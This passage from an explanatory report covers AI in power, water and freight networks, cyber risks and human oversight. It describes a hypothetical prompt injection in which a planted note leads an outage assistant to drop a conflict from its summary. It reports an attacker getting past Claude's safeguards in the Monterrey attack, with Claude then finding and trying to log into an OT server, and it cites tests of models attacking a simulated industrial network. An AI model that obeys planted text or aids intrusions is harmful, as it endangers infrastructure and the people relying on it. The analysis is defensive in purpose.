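| 3 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
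| 4 | 45.9 | 13.0 |
| 5 | 24.3 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 10.5 | 6.8 |

The model was better at every company, but its errors were still large. Even the smallest, 3.5 hours, is far more than the 30 minutes to spare in the crew example, although the error would probably be smaller for a short, routine repair. The model's first estimate for each outage was also its least accurate, and a controller may need to decide where to send crews at that point.

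The model's estimates are deliberately cautious. Exelon's customer surveys suggested that people mind power returning later than predicted more than they mind it returning earlier, so the training penalised estimates that were too early five times as heavily as those that were moderately too late. About 87% of restorations came sooner than predicted. That may suit customers, but a scheduling program that treated these figures as best guesses would usually overestimate repair times.

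The researchers tested the model on records of past storms, not during a live one. They trained and tested it on different storms but did not split the storms by date, so the model could have learned from storms later than the test storms. The test therefore doesn't show how the model would perform in future storms, after equipment or working practices had changed.

### Water and freight

These studies all concern electricity, and restoring power to a pumping station doesn't immediately restore a safe water supply. Starting a pump or closing a valve too quickly sends a pressure wave along the pipe. For a sudden change in flow, its size is approximately

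Δp = ρ × a × Δv

where ρ is the density of water, a is the speed of the wave and Δv is the change in the water's speed. With a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, a wave speed of 1,000 metres per second and a change of 1 metre per second, the surge is 10 bar, more than the normal pressure in many water mains. A plan that restarts every pump as soon as it has power could therefore burst weakened pipes.

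Loss of pressure can also let dirty groundwater into the pipes through leaks. The water company may then have to flush the pipes and test for bacteria, which usually takes about a day, before telling customers the water is safe to drink. In the crew example, letting the tank run dry for half an hour could leave people without safe tap water for much longer. This strengthens the case for B, C, A, but the electricity company's count of customer-hours wouldn't include the time without safe water.

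Freight has a similar problem with deadlines. If a container terminal closes for 24 hours while 100 containers an hour continue to arrive, 2,400 are waiting when it reopens. If it can then handle 120 an hour, it reduces the backlog by only 20 an hour and needs five days to clear it. On a first-come, first-served basis, a container of vaccines that arrives at reopening with 12 hours of cooling left will wait 20 hours, and the vaccines will spoil.

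Maximising the number of containers moved per hour might not help, because the program would first move those that the cranes can reach most easily. It needs data on which cargo can't wait, and a record marked "refrigerated" could refer to either fruit or vaccines. Staff may have to phone the shippers to find out.

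## How do cyberattacks and software faults reach physical networks through AI?

A vague cargo record or an outdated switch position can mislead an AI planner, and so can an attacker who breaks into the operator's computers. Both are possible because physical networks depend on data, software and communications. This dependence, called cyber coupling, lets faults spread between the physical network and the digital systems it relies on.

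An operator's own AI system can turn bad data into bad instructions, or attackers can use AI against equipment that contains none. The best-documented recent attacks involve attackers' AI or no significant AI, so the discussion of operators' AI below is based mainly on how such systems work, not on recorded incidents.

### From the sensor to the pump

In this hypothetical example, a water company's software determines when a pump should fill a tank. The table shows what happens to the water supply if each link in the chain is corrupted or lost.

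| Link | Corrupted | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The gauge shows a full tank, so the pump stays off and the tank runs dry | The software has to estimate the level, and the tank may run dry or overflow as the error grows |
| Communications | Old readings arrive as if they were new, or a command starts the wrong pump | The pump keeps its last setting, and nobody in the control room can see or change it |
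| Data store | The software plans from a false history and pumps too little or too much | Forecasts get worse, and staff can't trace the cause of a later failure |
| Model | Every site that uses the model pumps at the wrong times | Pumping continues on fixed schedules, at a higher cost |
| Recommendation | The screen shows a different plan from the one the model calculated, and the wrong pump runs | The controller plans by hand and may respond late |
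| Controller | A misled controller approves a harmful plan, or an intruder uses the controller's login | Nobody stops a bad command if the software acts unless stopped |
| Equipment | The pump starts too abruptly and bursts a main | The supply stops once the tank is empty |

Some protection should therefore sit outside the chain. An engineering rule is a fixed limit or interlock that operates independently of the AI, such as a float switch wired to shut off the pump when the tank is full. If the same limit is only a line in the pump's control program, anyone who can rewrite the program can remove it.

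### False readings that agree

Operators can catch many bad readings by checking them against physics. The change in the volume of water in a tank should equal inflow minus outflow. If the pump is off and a town is using 100 cubic metres an hour, a gauge that stays at 900 cubic metres must be wrong.

This check fails when the false readings agree with each other. Suppose a faulty communications unit at the tank resends yesterday's readings, which show 900 cubic metres when the tank now holds 300. The figures on the screen balance because they were all true yesterday. The software leaves the pump off, and three hours later the tank is empty while the screen shows 600 cubic metres. An intruder who could alter all the readings together could have the same effect. Grid operators' state estimators have the same weakness, because they look for readings that don't fit the rest.

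A controller can't detect this by comparing the AI's plan with a screen that shows the same readings, because the plan is sensible for a tank that holds 900 cubic metres. Testing the plan in a digital twin, as in the eGridGPT design, doesn't help either if the twin starts from those readings.

In another invented example, one plan in 100 rests on badly wrong data. If the controller checks a plan against that same data and it passes, the chance that the data are wrong is still 1%. Suppose the controller instead phones someone at the tank to read a gauge there, and this would expose wrong data 95% of the time. If the gauge confirms the screen, the chance that the data are wrong falls to

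(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99) ≈ 0.0005

or about one in 2,000. Checking against the screen is still useful for catching a model that has made a mistake with correct data. To catch bad data, the controller needs a measurement that reaches the control room by another route.

### Corrupted records and misleading text

Corrupted training data can do harm long after the original fault. Suppose a flow meter recorded only half of the town's water use for one year out of five. A simple forecast that averages all five years predicts 90 cubic metres an hour instead of 100. An optimiser then plans for the tank to fall from 1,200 cubic metres at 8 a.m. to 100 at midnight. Over those 16 hours the town uses 160 cubic metres more than forecast, so the tank runs dry about half an hour before midnight unless someone notices the level falling too fast.

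Repairing the meter doesn't correct the forecast, and testing may not reveal the error if the test data come from the same records. The operator can compare the records with an independent source, such as customers' bills. It can also keep dated copies of both the data and earlier models, so that staff who discover the corruption can restore clean versions.

Language-model assistants can also treat a sentence in a document as an instruction, because they receive both documents and instructions as text and can't reliably tell them apart. This problem is called prompt injection. An assistant like Genie, which reads free-text notes in outage requests, might process a note stating that a request needs no further review. An attacker could have planted the note, or a contractor could have pasted it from an old form. If the assistant then left a conflict out of its summary, staff might take a line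 out of service while its backup was also out, which would break the N-1 rule.

The harm could be worse if the assistant also had permission to send commands. A conventional program that checks the dates and equipment in every request would catch the conflict even if the summary omitted it.

### Losing a shared service

Many AI products run on a supplier's computers, so an operator can lose them through no fault of its own. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, warns that a fall in the AI market could make an application or its data unavailable overnight. Lee has a commercial interest in the subject because he runs Dragos, which sells security monitoring for OT, but he reasonably asks what suppliers have promised to keep running.

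If the lost service only gave advice, the controller has to plan without it. If it was operating equipment, the problem is more urgent because its last command may stay in force. A pump left on at 150 cubic metres an hour, in a town using 100, would fill 300 cubic metres of spare tank space in six hours and then overflow the tank. One defence is to give every command an expiry time, after which the pump returns to a fixed schedule.

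A fault at a shared supplier can also hit many operators at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that, by Microsoft's estimate, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines and hospitals. The update caused CrowdStrike's program to read memory it should not have, a conventional software fault that involved no attack or bad instruction from an AI system.

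CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-tracking software couldn't keep up with the changes. Southwest's scheduling had failed in a similar way in 2022, though the initial cause was different.

Shared software also weakens mutual aid, the agreements under which operators lend each other crews, equipment or expertise in an emergency. Suppose two neighbouring operators each have a 1% chance of losing their control-room software on a given day. Both will lose it on one day in 10,000 if the causes are independent, but on one day in 100 if the cause is always a bad update from the same supplier. When both lose it, neither can offer the other much help. The same problem would arise if many utilities used the same cloud-based AI model. Suppliers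 can reduce the risk by releasing each update to a few customers first.

### Power needs telecoms, and telecoms need power

After a blackout, controllers can lose the ability to operate switches remotely if the phone masts' batteries run out. This slows restoration, which keeps the masts without power for longer.

In a hypothetical example, a controller has to restore 20 substations and can do four an hour by remote control, so the job should take five hours. But the communications masts serving the unrestored areas have only four hours of battery life, so the link fails with four substations left. One crew visits them in turn, taking two hours at each. The job takes 12 hours instead of five, and one more hour of battery life would have prevented the delay. Crews can switch by hand, as they did in Ukraine after a cyberattack in 2015, but there are never enough of them to match the speed of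 remote control.

AI can make this loop worse. A restoration planner that runs in the cloud needs a working connection and a data centre, and may lose both when the operator most needs a plan. Operators can reduce this risk by installing longer-lasting batteries, restoring masts early and keeping their own radio network.

### The attack on Poland's energy sector

On 29 December 2025, attackers targeted at least 30 wind and solar farms, a large heat and power plant, and a manufacturer in Poland, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's national cyber incident response team. They used the farms' communications to reach physical equipment, and damaged the devices that connect the farms to the electricity distribution companies. The companies could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity.

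A senior minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. But CERT Polska found that although the attackers could have interrupted generation at the wind and solar farms, even losing all 30 would not have destabilised the grid. At the large heat and power plant, which serves nearly half a million customers, security software stopped an attempt to destroy data on more than 100 computers.

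The most serious physical effect was at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attackers' route from a wind farm, through a private mobile data network, to a device at the plant that still had its factory password. The attackers stopped the PLCs (small industrial computers) that ran a steam turbine and a water treatment system, and locked staff out of them.

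Staff began recovery at about 7:30 a.m., half an hour after the attack hit the control systems, while the attackers were still in the network. They reset the PLCs and reloaded backup copies of the control programs, and no customer lost heat or electricity. But the reset also erased the logs. Maintenance was under way, and the plant at first blamed a contractor's engineers. Investigators took more than three months to work out what had happened. Lee expects AI to make such investigations harder, because automated decisions add another possible cause. Operators can prepare by sending copies of their logs to a separate store that a reset can't erase.

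AI played no known part in the attacks on the energy sites. The only sign of AI use that CERT Polska reports is that a language model "likely" wrote one function in the data-destroying program used against the manufacturer. That function was slower than overwriting whole files, so any help from AI was of doubtful value.

Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska linked the main attacks to a group that analysts associate with Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security companies ESET and Dragos named a different group with moderate confidence. The Record reports that the attacks were formally attributed to the FSB in July 2026, but CERT Polska has not attributed the attack on the smaller plant.

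The same defences apply whoever was responsible. CERT Polska recommends that operators trust a private mobile network no more than the internet if they can't check its security, and that they prevent devices on it from connecting to each other without a good reason. It found the unsafe configuration was common in Poland and believes it is widespread elsewhere.

### Monterrey's water utility

AI played a much larger part in an attack on the water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, one of several attacks on Mexican public bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. The security company Gambit discovered the campaign and asked Dragos to examine the attack on the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 files, mostly malicious programs written by AI.

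The attacker had Anthropic's Claude plan the intrusion and write and revise the software for it, including a 17,000-line program. OpenAI's GPT models processed the information the attacker collected and wrote it up in Spanish. Claude initially objected to some requests, but Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the attacker eventually got around its safeguards. Anthropic confirmed this and banned the accounts. OpenAI said its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules, which is consistent with Dragos's account only if the tools refused some requests and not others.

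The attacker broke into the utility's office network in January 2026. SOCRadar, citing Gambit's findings, reports that the exposed data included about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 supplier bid records. While surveying the network, Claude found a server that linked the office computers to the utility's operational technology (OT), although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in OT. Claude classified the server as a valuable target and made automated attempts to log in.

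The attempts failed. Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had entered the OT network, and it describes no effect on the water supply. The attack did not involve a failure of any AI system belonging to the utility. The case is strong evidence that AI can point an attacker who knows little about OT towards it. It is weaker evidence that AI saved the attacker days or weeks, because Dragos compares the attack with how long such work usually takes, not with a similar attack carried out without AI. Dragos also found that the AI contributed no new techniques against industrial equipment, so ordinary defences such as strong login checks and separate office and OT networks still apply.

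### The US warning of August 2026

News reports in August 2026 described AI-generated attacks on US infrastructure. Their official source is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA. It concerns the same family of devices that the attackers stopped at the smaller Polish plant. Unidentified attackers had been using AI to write programs that resembled legitimate monitoring tools and could read and change the PLCs' data. Energy and water were among the most targeted sectors.

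The agencies judged that the attackers were probably exploring these systems and preparing for later disruption. They list possible consequences, including damaged equipment, injuries and altered safety interlocks, but report no case of any of them. *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an entry in the OECD's incident database, treats harm as having already occurred. The entry's text is AI-generated, and the advisory doesn't support its claim. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, more accurately describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing.

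The agencies also write that AI "dramatically" reduces the skill and time such attacks require. They give no measurements and don't explain how they know that AI wrote the programs. They may have evidence they can't publish, but an outsider can't judge how large the effect is.

Their advice is mostly conventional. Operators should list their PLCs, update them, disconnect them from the internet and restrict who can change their programs. They should also compare the software on each device with a trusted copy and investigate any change that has no work order. Some owners may not know that their devices are exposed, because an outside contractor set up the remote access.

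### Tests on simulated industrial systems

Public tests suggest that AI's ability to attack industrial systems improved quickly in 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated industrial network called "Cooling Tower", where they have to complete a seven-step attack. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview couldn't complete it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 couldn't either. The Decoder reports that both models failed at the ordinary IT steps before they reached the control system. AISI cautioned that the Mythos result didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking operational technology.

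A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the simulation in three of ten attempts, the first success by any model, according to the AISI post quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but they do show that a model can now complete the task.

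AI can also help defenders. In *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report that their AI agent at one point ranked in the top ten of more than 1,000 teams in a 48-hour industrial security competition. The tasks included analysing malicious software and network records, which an operator's staff would need to do after an attack. However, the researchers were testing their own system, and the competition didn't put a working plant at risk.

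In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested a more recent model on general cyber tasks. The model consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. A PLC that is exposed to the internet or still has its factory password is not hardened.

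## Can human controllers notice an AI error and act in time?

When an AI system gives a bad instruction, the last defence is often a controller who overrides it. To do this, the controller has to detect that something is wrong, diagnose the cause, decide what to do, and act before the network reaches its limit.

### A time budget

In this invented example, an AI system has made a switching change that overloads a power line. The line can carry the extra power for 15 minutes before automatic equipment disconnects it.

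| Step | What the controller does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notices that the flow on the line is above its rating | 4 |
| Diagnose | Rules out a faulty meter and traces the overload to the AI's change | 6 |
| Decide | Chooses to reduce one power station's output and raise another's | 2 |
| Act | Phones both stations and waits for their output to change | 5 |
| Total | | 17 |

The controller makes the right decision but finishes two minutes late. An alarm that cut detection to one minute would reduce the total to 14 minutes.

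A plan also needs margin, because the same steps take longer on some days than on others. If the total time averages 13 minutes and follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of three minutes, the controller would still miss the 15-minute limit about one time in four.

AI advice speeds up only part of this work. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that suggests actions to a grid controller in less than three seconds. The controller still has to check the suggestion, phone other staff and wait for equipment to respond. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, 2024) criticises AI systems that offer a finished recommendation and ignore the rest of the decision. In the example, a recommendation would mainly shorten the two minutes spent deciding. If the AI caused the overload because it had wrong data, its next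 recommendation may also be wrong.

Controllers may detect a danger too late to prevent an accident. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?*, written while the investigation was still under way, reports that controllers saw warnings at least 20 seconds before the collision and tried to alert both aircraft. The warnings came from conventional software, not AI.

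### Events that leave only seconds

Some faults leave no time for a person to take even the first step. When a grid suddenly loses a power station, its frequency starts to fall at a rate of roughly

(ΔP × f₀) / (2 × H × S)

where ΔP is the lost generation, f₀ is the normal frequency and S is the total capacity of the generators still running. H is the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning parts could supply that capacity. Suppose a 50-hertz grid with S at 30,000 megawatts and H at four seconds loses 1,500 megawatts. The frequency falls by 0.31 hertz per second. If nothing else responded, it would reach 49 hertz, where many European grids start disconnecting customers automatically, in about three seconds.

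Short circuits, which protective relays clear, are faster still. Automatic equipment must therefore handle both kinds of event. People can use their judgement only beforehand, when they choose the settings, or afterwards, during restoration. The same applies to an AI system that acts within a second. A controller may have the formal right to stop it but can't do so in time.

### Bainbridge's argument

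Even when a controller has minutes to act, automation can leave them badly prepared to do so. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including the hardest cases. Automation also takes away the routine work that keeps people in practice. When it fails, someone whose skills have faded has to handle an unusually difficult problem.

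Bainbridge also observed that people can't watch closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. She added that they need to know the current state of a process before they can control it, and they normally build up that knowledge by running it. Plant operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. A controller who suddenly has to take over from an AI system gets no such preparation, and in the example above, 15 minutes of preparation would use up all the time available.

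She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human help, may require the greatest investment in training. Her argument was about conventional automation, but it also applies to AI because it doesn't depend on how the software works. It applies most strongly to AI that acts unless a controller stops it. A controller who receives recommendations and enters each command still practises entering commands, though perhaps not diagnosing problems.

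Aviation researchers have studied the same problem. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes how people who mainly monitor automation become less attentive, lose skills and lose situation awareness, which is their understanding of what is happening now and what is likely to happen next. It proposes measuring controllers' brain activity and eye movements, and changing the level of automation when their vigilance falls.

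### Automation bias and alarm floods

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, affects whether controllers notice an error. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* distinguishes people who fail to act on an accurate signal from those who follow a misleading one and those who respond too late. Complacency is more likely when automation is highly reliable. In one experiment the paper cites, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still did worse than people working by hand.

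A more accurate AI system could make each remaining error harder to catch. If a system makes ten recommendations per shift and gets one in 1,000 wrong, a controller would face an error about once every 100 shifts, after about 999 correct recommendations.

Automation bias varies a lot between groups. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US Military Academy. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four that found no bias gave experts tasks that suited their work.

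This suggests that working controllers are less prone to the bias than most experiments imply, because they know the network and have reason to care about the result. But other studies have found complacency in experts as well as novices.

Too many alarms can be as harmful as too few. Choi, Jain and colleagues write in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (2024) that about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres in the United States process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds. A single fault can set off alarms at many of these substations. The industrial standard ISA-18.2 treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an alarm flood. If a storm set off 300 alarms, a controller who took five seconds to read each one would need 25 minutes to read them all.

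AI could help controllers by grouping alarms that have the same cause, but it could also hide an important one. *Learning to run a power network with trust* offers a way to study this trade-off in simulation. It treats a controller's attention as a budget that shrinks with each alarm, so the software has to limit its alarms to cases where confidence in its plan is low.

### Tests in power, rail and air traffic control

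The most informative experiment would be to plant known AI errors in a realistic simulator and count how many of those errors working controllers catch in time. The main recent studies of power-grid controllers have not done this.

The grid operator TenneT uses an AI tool called GridOptions in a control room. The tool looks up to 24 hours ahead and offers controllers several plans for relieving overloaded lines, with evidence for and against each. People make every decision. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-Abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as one of the first such tools in a control room.

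Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. All eight completed 11 small tasks, such as finding an overloaded line, and four operators needed no help. Three operators also rated their workload, which came out at zero out of 100, but the researchers had chosen two of the three because they had done so well on the tasks. Trust was moderate, at 69 out of 100.

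These are good results for a usability test. But the test included no situation in which the AI gave poor advice, as the researchers acknowledge, so it did not measure an error rate or the share of errors caught. Eight people would also be too few for a reliable estimate. If each had faced one planted error and caught it, the chance of missing the next one could still be as high as about 31%, at 95% confidence.

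The study was part of AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for electricity, rail and air traffic control. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the European Commission's CORDIS summary of the project up to September 2025, describes 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios, simulated cyberattacks and failures, and protocols for measuring workload and trust. It does not report how many AI errors controllers catch. Such results may come later, since the research portal AIODP lists the project as running until March 2027.

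Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory with a replica of a utility control room, has tested a tool called ACAT that sometimes gave poor advice. ACAT used a neural network to recommend ways of keeping a simulated grid secure after the loss of a line or transformer. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) had one participant work through seven scenarios with and without the tool.

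He was slower with ACAT in four scenarios and faster in three, partly because he remembered an earlier solution. The published times have no unit. If they are in seconds, as seems likely, his slowest run with ACAT took just over 15 minutes, compared with about eight on his first attempt at the same scenario without it. The experiment's operations manual allowed 15 minutes for correcting several serious problems. But his solution with ACAT in that scenario was better, with about half the score on a measure of how many changes he made to the grid.

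ACAT too often recommended cutting off customers, which is a last resort. The participant solved every scenario without doing so. ACAT also identified equipment by number, while controllers use substation names. Heart-rate measurements suggested that the participant's mental workload was higher with ACAT in three of six scenarios and lower in one, although his own ratings barely differed.

His own judgement was sometimes wrong too. In one scenario he tested a plan that solved the problem, but when he carried it out he omitted a step he was confident was unnecessary, and the simulated grid still breached its limits. The study had only one participant and didn't count incorrect recommendations, so it can't be used to estimate how often either kind of mistake happens, but it shows that the same person can make both on the same task.

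PNNL's more recent work is about training. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes simulator sessions with staff from four utilities, in which a trainer stopped to ask what had changed, what it meant and what would happen next. Staff had particular difficulty handling alarms, and moving between workstations made this harder. The laboratory now plans to record which displays controllers open after a fault and compare them with an ideal sequence. If the ideal has five displays and a controller opens four of them plus one that isn't needed, the content score is 4/(4 + 1 + 1), or 67%. The comparison could show where detection and diagnosis go wrong, which a pass or fail grade can't. PNNL has also designed training in which staff study examples that an AI system has classified correctly and incorrectly.

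Europe's Rail's *D32.4* (2026) reports that automatic train operation in the Netherlands increased traffic controllers' workload because its information didn't match their existing software and procedures. This integration problem could arise as easily with conventional automation as with AI.

The evidence from air traffic control is older but addresses errors more directly. In one simulator experiment, an automated aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft improved experienced controllers' performance and reduced their workload when it was reliable. When the aid was inaccurate, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

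### What student samples cannot show

Working controllers are few and busy, so many experiments use students. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* had 204 undergraduates direct simulated air traffic, half of them with a higher degree of automation than the rest. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) put 92 people with an average age of 25 in charge of a simulated chemical plant. They had some training in chemical engineering, but only some knew about control-room work.

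Experiments like these can compare designs. If people who use one display consistently catch more errors than similar people who use another, the display is probably the reason. But the experiments can't measure how much skill a controller loses after five years of working with AI, because students don't have that skill to begin with. The experiments also can't show what happens when a controller knows the local network well, can consult colleagues, or would have to answer for a blackout.

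Short experiments also make errors far more common than they are in real operations. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* describes a 24-minute air traffic simulation in which the automation malfunctions for the last eight minutes. This is practical for studying how people respond to faults, but it shows little about how well they would notice the first fault in several months.

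### The blackout of August 2003

The best-known case of control-room staff failing to notice a fault involved conventional software rather than AI. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The final report of the U.S.–Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) traces its start to northern Ohio, where the alarm software of the utility FirstEnergy stopped working at about 2:14 p.m. The controllers didn't know the software had failed, so they took the lack of alarms as a sign that the grid was working normally.

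Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three high-voltage lines touched trees and disconnected. Other companies phoned with reports that didn't match the controllers' screens, but the controllers didn't recognise what the calls meant. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the failed servers but didn't check with the control room that the alarms were working again. The regional coordinator might have noticed the problem, but its analysis software wasn't fully working for much of the afternoon.

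The controllers realised at about 3:42 p.m. that their system was faulty, nearly an hour and a half after the alarms had stopped. A fourth major line disconnected at 4:06 p.m., and the failure spread across the region within minutes. The task force concluded that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line disconnected could have prevented the wider blackout. The controllers had 24 minutes to diagnose the problem and decide whether to do this, without a reliable picture of the grid. Working alarms would have given them about an hour, starting when the first line failed.

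The case is evidence about AI only by analogy, but an AI system that filters alarms could fail in the same way. If it stops working, or wrongly marks an alarm as unimportant, the controller sees the same quiet screen as on a normal day.

### Flint's lead pipes

In Flint, Michigan, people disregarded useful advice from an AI. After corrosive water had drawn lead from the city's pipes, Flint began replacing the service lines that connect homes to the mains. Its records were often wrong, so nobody knew which lines contained lead or galvanised steel, the two materials the city was replacing. Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues built a statistical model to predict this, which they describe in *ActiveRemediation* (2018). The model learned from each excavation and suggested where to dig to reduce its own uncertainty.

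The measure of success was the hit rate, the share of excavations that found a hazardous pipe. Eric Schwartz, one of the model's builders, told Michigan Public (2019) that the rate was around 80% to 82% early on. MLive's *Flint replaces more lead pipes using predictive model, researchers say* reports that 8,833 excavations in 2017 found 6,228 hazardous pipes, or about 70%. In 2018 the city hired the engineering firm AECOM to run the programme, and AECOM didn't use the model to decide where to dig. Crews excavated at 10,531 properties and found about 1,567 hazardous pipes, a hit rate of 15%.

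Hit rates from two different years aren't directly comparable, because the crews dug in different areas each year and may already have dug at the most obvious sites by the second. *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) therefore compares the model's pre-2018 predictions with what the crews found in each voting precinct.

| Precincts | Excavations in 2018 | Predicted hit rates | Actual hit rates |
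|---|---|---|---|
| The five with the most excavations | 1,565 | 5–35% | 0–35% |
| The five with the highest predictions | 74 | 84–93% | 87–100% in the three where crews dug |

Most of the fall was therefore due to where the crews dug. For the first group, the model's average prediction, weighted by the number of excavations, was 19%. The actual figure was about 8%, so its predictions were too high in most of these precincts, but they correctly indicated that these were poor places to look. Crews hardly dug in the precincts where the model predicted the most lead, although the firm had the predictions.

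Flint paid contractors $5,000 to replace a pipe and $3,000 for an excavation that didn't lead to a replacement. With a hit rate of r, the average cost of each replacement was

5,000 + 3,000 × (1/r − 1)

which comes to about $6,300 at 70% and $22,000 at 15%.

Bridge Michigan reported that the reasons for dropping the model were unknown. A city might reasonably want to check every neighbourhood, since even an excavation that finds copper tells a household that its pipe is safe. But that would not explain why the homes most likely to have unsafe pipes should wait.

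Flint had plenty of time to correct the mistake. According to Webb and colleagues, the hit rate was below 20% in every month of 2018, yet the city returned to the model only after a lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group. Hit rates in 2019 nearly returned to their earlier level. Webb and colleagues built the model and had an interest in its success, but their 2018 figures come from excavation records that the lawsuit forced the city to publish. NRDC's *Flint Map Shows Progress, Reveals Where Lead Likely Remains* describes how the city then shared new inspection results to update the model, and how residents could see its predictions on a public map.

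### When overrides improve results

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work to list four conditions for effective oversight. People need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise an error, control over their own actions (which fatigue can take away), and the motivation to do the job properly. FirstEnergy's controllers had the power to intervene but lacked the knowledge to recognise the error. Flint's managers had both the power and the knowledge, but still chose worse places to dig than the model did.

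Two more conditions follow from the time budget and from Flint. The person needs enough time for all four steps, and should have information that the AI lacks or a good reason to think it is wrong. In Faas and colleagues' workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. A controller would do better to concentrate on recommendations that conflict with an independent measurement or where an error would have serious consequences.

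Employers can also discourage controllers from overriding AI. BlueSky Thinking reports an experiment by researchers at two German business schools in which workers were often penalised for rejecting AI advice, even when their own decisions turned out better. A controller who expects to be penalised has a reason to accept an AI plan they doubt.

To find out whether overrides help, an operator needs four counts. Here they are for 1,000 recommendations, with invented numbers.

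| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Controller accepted | 900 correct acceptances | 20 mistaken acceptances |
| Controller overrode | 50 mistaken overrides | 30 correct overrides |

The controllers caught 60% of the AI's errors (30 of 50), but most of their overrides were mistaken (50 of 80). An override rate of 8% would reveal neither fact. If each correct override saves £10,000 and each mistaken one costs £2,000, the overrides are worth

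30 × £10,000 − 50 × £2,000 = £200,000

If the AI improved to only five errors in 1,000 recommendations and the controllers behaved as before, they would catch three errors and wrongly reject about 52 good recommendations, for a net loss of £74,000. Overrides would save money overall only if each correct one saved more than about £35,000. In a network where a single error could cause a blackout, a correct override might save far more than that.

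The counts are hard to obtain because nobody sees what a rejected plan would have done. Flint could check the model's predictions by digging, but a grid operator would have to replay the plan in a simulator, preferably with measurements that the AI didn't use. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes measuring mistaken acceptances by planting errors in the AI's output during an exercise and seeing who catches them by checking other data. An operator should run such exercises in a simulator and include some in which the AI fails to raise a necessary warning, since controllers then have no recommendation to reject.

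## How is an override designed so that it works when needed?

A controller who catches an AI error in time still needs an override that works. The simplest override is a switch that turns the AI off, but a running network needs instructions all the time, so something else has to supply them as soon as the AI stops.

### Why switching off is often not safe

A safe state is a condition in which equipment can remain without causing harm. Stopping a circular saw puts it in a safe state, but shutting down a power grid does not, because cutting off its customers is itself harmful.

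There are two common ways to keep a network running when the AI stops. With hold-last-value, equipment keeps following its last instruction, or software keeps using its last reading, until a new one arrives. A handover transfers control to a person or another program, along with the information they need to continue. The table gives a hypothetical case from each of three sectors.

| The AI's job | Safe state | Hold-last-value | Handover |
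|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: sets power stations' output every five minutes | Stations keep running within the N-1 rule, and conventional controls correct the frequency | Works for a few minutes, until demand changes | The controller sets outputs by hand, starting from a list of current outputs and spare capacity |
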